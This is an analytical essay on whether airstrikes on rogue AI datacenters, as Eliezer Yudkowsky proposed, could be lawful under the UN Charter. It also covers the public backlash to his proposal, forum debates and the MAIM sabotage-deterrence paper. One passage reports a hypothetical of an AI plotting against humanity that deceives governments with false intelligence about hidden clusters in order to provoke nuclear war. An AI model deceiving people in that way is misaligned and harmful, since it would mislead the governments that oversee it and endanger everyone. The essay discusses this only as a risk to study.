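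### What the Security Council could do

Self-defence fails mainly because there is no attack, but the Security Council can authorise force without one. This makes the LessWrong commenter's reply more promising. He argued that a strike would "necessarily be legal" if all the great powers supported an AI treaty and the Council supervised its application. If a state attacked another's AI infrastructure on its own, he said, lawyers could no doubt find an argument for it, but others would resist that argument.

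The great powers could not make the strike lawful by treaty alone, even if they were the Security Council's five permanent members. They would have to act through the Council, under the UN Charter.

They would first have the Council determine under Article 39 that unauthorised work on superintelligence is a threat to the peace. The Council has wide discretion here and does not have to identify an aggressor or find hostile intent. In 2014 it described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security.

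The Council could then impose the ban on everyone. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out its decisions, a duty that prevails over their other treaties. The model is Resolution 1540 of 2004, which ordered all states to adopt laws against terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It bound India, Israel and Pakistan although they had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some governments objected that the Council was legislating for the world, a role the Charter does not plainly give it, and they would object more strongly to a ban on a commercial technology. Still, such a resolution would answer the critics' point about non-parties, because a country that had refused the AI treaty would be bound through the Charter, which it had accepted.

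Even after imposing a binding ban, the Security Council would need a further decision under Article 42 to authorise bombing. Resolution 1540, for example, did not authorise force. The Council usually authorises it with the phrase "all necessary means", as it did in 1990 for the war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The wording should be explicit, because many governments and lawyers rejected the American claim in 2003 that older resolutions on Iraq still authorised an invasion. If the resolution named the site, set a deadline and authorised the site's destruction, an airstrike that kept to those terms would not breach the UN Charter's ban on force.

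Any permanent member could veto these decisions. Weise reports that, as of 2012, the Council had never authorised force solely because of proliferation, and she suggests the veto is the likely reason. Suspected proliferators are often friendly with a permanent member.

### North Korea, and then Russia

In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky supposes that North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals AI chips and builds an unmonitored datacenter. He would have diplomats tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the site will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If diplomacy failed, he would go ahead with the strike. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but does not think the possibility should stop the strike.

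Self-defence would not cover this, because neither stealing chips nor running them in secret is an armed attack, though the theft is a crime and perhaps a breach of sanctions. The United States might borrow its argument about Iran and say that the Korean War never legally ended, since the fighting stopped in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty. The Security Council rejected a similar claim in 1951, when Egypt relied on its unfinished war with Israel to justify stopping ships in the Suez Canal. The Council held that neither side could reasonably claim to be an active belligerent after two and a half years of armistice, and the Korean armistice has lasted more than seventy years.

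The Security Council could lawfully authorise the strike. It treated North Korea's first nuclear test as a threat to the peace in 2006, and could treat the datacenter the same way. It could order North Korea to close the site and admit inspectors, impose sanctions if it refused, and then authorise the strike. As a UN member, North Korea would be bound by the Council's decisions even though it had refused to join the AI treaty.

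Yudkowsky's example has the United States and China on the same side, which removes two possible vetoes. Britain and France would probably support the strike too. Russia might not, as in 2024 it signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea and vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the country. If Russia vetoed the strike, the coalition would have only the self-defence argument, which had already failed. Under Weise's proposal, which states have not adopted, a resolution that won nine votes but was vetoed would count as a failure by the Council to act, which is one of the conditions for attacking without its approval.

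If Russia builds the datacenter instead, the self-defence analysis stays the same, because Article 51 requires an armed attack whoever builds it. But Russia could block the Security Council route by vetoing the finding of a threat, the order to stop or the authorisation of force. Even if Russia had voted for a general ban years earlier, when it had no such project, and was now breaking international law by building, it could still veto any attempt to enforce the ban against it. The UN General Assembly can recommend action when a veto blocks the Council, but on the usual view its recommendation cannot make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

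The coalition's airstrike would then legally be an armed attack on Russia. Russia could use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence and ask its allies to join in, though a nuclear response to the loss of one building would almost certainly be disproportionate. The coalition would have no lawful claim to a military response of its own.

The LessWrong commenter partly anticipated this problem when he imagined the five permanent members policing the rest of the world with little patience while being "collegial" among themselves. But Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, and both have a veto. The Council could lawfully authorise an airstrike on a datacenter in North Korea, but either of the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence first could block a resolution authorising a strike on its own territory.

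## The wider backlash, and the defence that the force would be lawful

After the op-ed appeared in 2023, many people accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, or even for nuclear war. Others took the proposal more seriously and argued that the threat would fail, or that the risk from AI was too small to justify it. These were the most prominent reactions, and they had little to do with the UN Charter. Yudkowsky answered the accusation of violence by saying that he wanted lawful force, so his defence depends on whether the force would be legal.

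### Violence and nuclear strikes

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching the technology. The article quoted his actual words but treated a willingness to risk a nuclear exchange as a nuclear threat, the misreading he corrected on 31 March. Its better argument was that an American or Chinese airstrike on the other's datacenter would start a war, since the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon and would hardly tolerate a raid on San Antonio. VICE also thought it absurd to risk nuclear war to prevent the AI Yudkowsky fears, because nuclear weapons already exist and that AI does not.

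Yudkowsky had given the nuclear reading some support himself. In a podcast, he imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. His institute posted the transcript two weeks before the op-ed. A reader quoted the remark in the comments on his 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, but added that Yudkowsky had since retracted it.

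In the essay, Yudkowsky complains that opponents invented quotations in which he proposed "nuking" or bombing datacenters. The nuking claim is plainly false. "Bombing" is a fair enough description of an airstrike, but it leaves out that states would carry out the strike to protect a ban already in force. Without that context, a reader might imagine what Yudkowsky calls "some guy with a truck bomb". He says TIME gave him one day to write the op-ed, and that he mentioned the airstrike partly because critics would otherwise have said he didn't realise that somebody might have to enforce his treaty.

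The op-ed also came up at a White House briefing. According to *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter quoted the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. She said a "comprehensive process" on AI was under way and pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights from the previous October. Asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she gave much the same answer and thanked the reporter for the drama. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the reporter as Peter Doocy and the author of the prediction as Yudkowsky. Doocy never mentioned the proposed airstrike, so the exchange is not evidence of what the government thought of it.

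### Would the threat work?

On 30 March 2023, titotal (2023), in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, asked EA Forum readers to imagine the roles reversed, with Xi Jinping convinced that AI was about to kill everyone and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research or face airstrikes on datacenters in Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance that the Americans would comply below 1%, because they would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums, from China and from imitators, if they gave in. They would probably speed up their AI research instead, with less care for safety, and hide datacenters from bombers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

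titotal admitted that Yudkowsky had in mind a group of states bound by a treaty. But if a nuclear-armed country refused to join and negotiations failed, the coalition would be in the same position as Xi. Another commenter, RobertM, thought "blackmail" was the wrong word, because the coalition would not be trying to extract concessions and would have no second demand to make. It would only want no datacenter above a certain size to exist. Daniel_Eth, too, saw bombing as the last step, after milder measures had failed.

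titotal replied by comparing two treaties that are identical except that one has a clause about bombing datacenters in nuclear-armed countries. They differ only if a nuclear-armed country starts building a large cluster. In that case, titotal thought, the clause might work if an AI had already killed millions of people and both sides had come to see such clusters as super-weapons. Otherwise the coalition would be back to issuing Xi's ultimatum.

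This comparison leaves out the country that never starts building because of the clause. The American strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterring someone from acting from compelling them to undo what they have done, and thought compelling was usually harder. Xi's ultimatum is an attempt to compel, whereas Yudkowsky wants the warning to come before anyone builds. But titotal's point about shared fear is still a serious problem for Yudkowsky. A government that fears superintelligence has little reason to build it, so the coalition would need its threat mainly against governments that do not share the fear. Those governments are also the most likely to think the coalition is bluffing.

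titotal also argued that states frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have plenty of other options. They could put billions or even trillions into research on making AI safe, and could cut a rogue country off from trade, the internet and computer chips. RobertM agreed that such measures would come first, but said they work partly because bombing remains the fallback. Larks, another commenter, pointed out that societies take murder seriously and still need armed police. David Mathers objected that this would justify state violence against any threat at all, and a commenter called dsj noted that most treaties rely on economic sanctions or on each side's ability to stop complying, without any threat of war.

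titotal's moral example was Uganda building an AI to cure a disease that plagues the country. Foreign governments with which it has no treaty order it to stop, and bomb it when it refuses. RobertM thought the case far-fetched, and said nobody may force others to play Russian roulette for the sake of an unrelated benefit. Daniel_Eth was willing to see states enforce such a ban even against a non-party, but conceded that governments have used false claims about weapons of mass destruction as cover for other wars. The example is the moral counterpart of the legal objection, because Uganda has promised nothing and attacked nobody. Yudkowsky's possible exemption for biology might cover it, if he kept the exemption.

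titotal's last worry was that an AI plotting against humanity could start a nuclear war by convincing the world that Russia was hiding clusters that did not exist, much as false reports about Iraqi weapons preceded the 2003 invasion. RobertM answered that people in that world would already be doomed, and Daniel_Eth that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would hardly need such a plan. These replies deal with the scheming AI but not with bad intelligence. Governments were wrong about Iraq without any AI to deceive them, and Yudkowsky would have them act on intelligence that a country is building a cluster.

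### How likely does doom have to be?

titotal did not condemn Yudkowsky, and thought the plan might make sense for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near 100%. Another critic on the EA Forum was blunter. If the chance is above 99%, this critic wrote, it is worth massively increasing the risk of nuclear war, but below 20%, where the critic placed most AI experts, the plan is "absolutely insane". One reply was that even a 15% risk of extinction should scare people far more than nuclear war does. Another was that countries already accept slightly higher nuclear risks for smaller goals, as they may have done by arming Ukraine. The critic thought bombing China was in no way comparable, and asked how likely a nuclear war would be after an American strike on a Chinese datacenter, and how much of the danger from AI the strategy would remove.

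The answers to those two questions matter at least as much as the overall chance of doom. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a credible threat of force would halve that chance but add two percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. The threat looks worthwhile, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But if the threat fails, the coalition has to bomb. If the strike has an even chance of starting a nuclear war and lowers the risk of extinction by only half a percentage point, it looks terrible. Two people who both accept the 10% figure could therefore disagree about the plan because only one of them expects the threat to work.

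It can also make sense to threaten something that would be disastrous to carry out. One defender compared the plan to NATO's promise to fight for any member that is invaded. A global nuclear war would be worse than losing one country, but people support the promise because it makes an invasion less likely.

People also disagree about what the percentage measures. titotal thought the chance that any individual cluster would cause the apocalypse was "miniscule". A commenter on LessWrong similarly put the risk of catastrophe this century above 10%, but the risk from any single system trained in the next five years below 1%. On these estimates, one strike would remove very little danger. Yudkowsky defends the strike on the grounds that a ban has to hold everywhere. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, since everyone would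 still die, only slightly later. He is therefore weighing the strike against the collapse of the whole ban, which is fair only if tolerating one rogue cluster would cause that collapse.

### Predictable force and lawful force

Yudkowsky set out his main defence on 30 March 2023, in a note to the TIME article. He wrote that people who break a law go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape, and that an effective treaty may likewise lead to sanctions that starve families, or to war. He cited George Orwell's warning that governments win support for brutal policies with euphemisms, and said he had been frank about the harm so that honest opponents could argue it was too great. He did not claim that lawful force is always right. For example, he thinks laws that block new housing are wrong, but also that shooting a city councillor for enforcing them would harm society.

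Yudkowsky returned to the distinction between lawful force and private violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argues that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, and that it comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn. In his example, someone who pays their taxes knows that the police will not come for them, whereas nobody can plan around attacks by strangers. He also argues that private violence could not stop superintelligence, because others would carry on if one researcher or company dropped out. He wants Altman to be subject to the same ban as everyone else, with nothing to fear except the state's enforcement of it.

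This is a good answer to people who accuse Yudkowsky of inciting private attacks, but not to the legal objection. He uses "lawful" for force that states announce in advance and that the target can avoid by complying. The coalition could publish its rules years ahead and warn North Korea repeatedly, but a strike would still violate the UN Charter unless North Korea had launched an armed attack or the Security Council had authorised force.

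The comparison with police has the same weakness. A police officer enforces the law of a state that has authority over the suspect, while the coalition has no such authority over a non-party. A fairly sympathetic commenter on the EA Forum asked whether an agreement among NATO members would entitle them to threaten China, or would be more like the mafia sending threatening letters to AI developers. The commenter also asked whether, if China joined, they could all then threaten Russia. Within a country, people can tell when a law has become legitimate because there is an agreed process for passing it. The commenter was bothered that Yudkowsky had said so little about the equivalent between states, but thought almost everyone was confused about this.

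The process in the UN Charter is the nearest thing states have to Yudkowsky's short list. It lets a government know that other countries may use force against it in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation, or with that government's consent. A coalition that bombs on its own authority adds another case to the list, and other coalitions could then add theirs. Yudkowsky might answer that "do not build a large cluster" is a much clearer rule than the law on imminent attacks. That clarity would make the strike easier to foresee and avoid, but it would not make it legal.

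Some readers of the essay doubted that state force is predictable. One accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but pointed out that governments often make exceptions to their own rules. A reader in Russia wrote that laws there are so broad that everyone breaks some of them, which means nobody can stay safe by obeying. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states, but a worldwide ban would also have to work in states that function badly.

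### Could international law stop anyone?

Another writer replying to the 2026 essay, also on LessWrong, agreed that attacking researchers is wrong and strategically stupid, but argued that international law cannot prevent extinction either. The writer said that powerful states ignore the law when it suits them, so a ban would not hold. Those who raised the legal objection in 2023 had instead argued that a treaty could not authorise the strike.

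The critic's first example was North Korea, which joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway. The second was Ukraine, which gave up its nuclear warheads in 1994 in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and was later invaded by Russia. One commenter answered that 21 years passed between North Korea's signature and its first test, which suggests the treaty achieved something, and that foreign governments have sent Ukraine a lot of military aid even though they didn't think humanity was at stake. The assurances to Ukraine also never promised that anyone would go to war for it, so they are a poor guide to a treaty that explicitly threatens force.

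The critic's argument about incentives is stronger. American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, but a government that builds superintelligence first may expect to win outright. The critic thinks such a government would usually be mistaken, because an AI nobody can control would be a catastrophe for its builder too. But governments act on what they believe, and scientists disagree about the danger. The commenter replied that officials still associate AI mainly with autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that their minds must be changed before any treaty is possible. Another, more pessimistic commenter thought the US government and the leading AI companies had already decided to race, so a handful of Americans stood in the way of a treaty.

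A ban would also be hard to police. A state might spread AI training across tens of thousands of ordinary servers, whereas enriching uranium takes rare material and large, recognisable plants. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed. The commenter suspected that any network of servers large enough to matter would be easy to detect, but was not certain.

The critic mainly feared that careful companies would obey the ban while dictatorships cheated. The Soviet Union did so after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, running a secret germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. The commenter thought that even a flawed treaty would gain at least a decade, because China would need that long to catch up if the Americans stopped. That seems optimistic, since a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* estimated that China was only a year or two behind.

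The critic had no alternative beyond a much wider search for solutions. Another commenter pointed out that domestic laws often go unenforced too, and nobody concludes that countries should stop passing them. This is a reasonable defence of trying for a treaty, but it does not justify the airstrike, because a coalition that wants other states to take international law seriously would weaken its own case by breaking the UN Charter.

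### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a country that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the possible methods range from cyberattacks on datacenters to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

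The rivals in this scheme do not need a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the claim that capable nations would probably threaten any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. Physical strikes by these rivals would be at least as hard to justify in law as strikes by Yudkowsky's coalition, which would itself be obeying the limits it enforced. The ban on force applies whether or not the attacker has signed an AI treaty, and a rival's growing lead is not an armed attack.

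The paper nevertheless got a much calmer reception. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, invited Hendrycks onto its podcast, where the host called the concept "provocative" and asked why the three had chosen that moment to publish. A LessWrong commenter responding to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* praised the paper's "surprising candor", particularly about missile strikes on datacenters, but disliked that it presented what its authors wanted as inevitable.

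That framing may partly explain the difference in reception. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters", which reads as a forecast, whereas Yudkowsky told governments to be willing to carry out such attacks.

Commenters on LessWrong suggested other reasons. One, who works on policy in Washington, did not understand why AI policy people found the subject embarrassing, since US officials had already said they might answer some cyberattacks with military force. This commenter wrote that in Washington it would be a gaffe to call something a major national security threat and then rule out force. Another replied that people in AI policy had watched others mock Yudkowsky and decided not to risk being mocked too. Some had told this second commenter that Yudkowsky's mention of military force was among the worst things anyone had done for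 AI policy.

A third commentator thought the op-ed itself was partly to blame. It set out no milder steps leading up to a strike, did not explain how to reach the agreement or track the chips, and expected officials to accept the danger based on a general argument. The commentator also noted that Yudkowsky was proposing to strike first, whereas the Washington examples were about retaliation. By 2025, so many different people were worried about AI that one controversial article no longer affected how all of them were seen.

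Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could also treat bombing as unlikely because rival states would have quieter methods to try first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that they present physical attacks as a last resort, but warns that the quieter methods may stop working. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".
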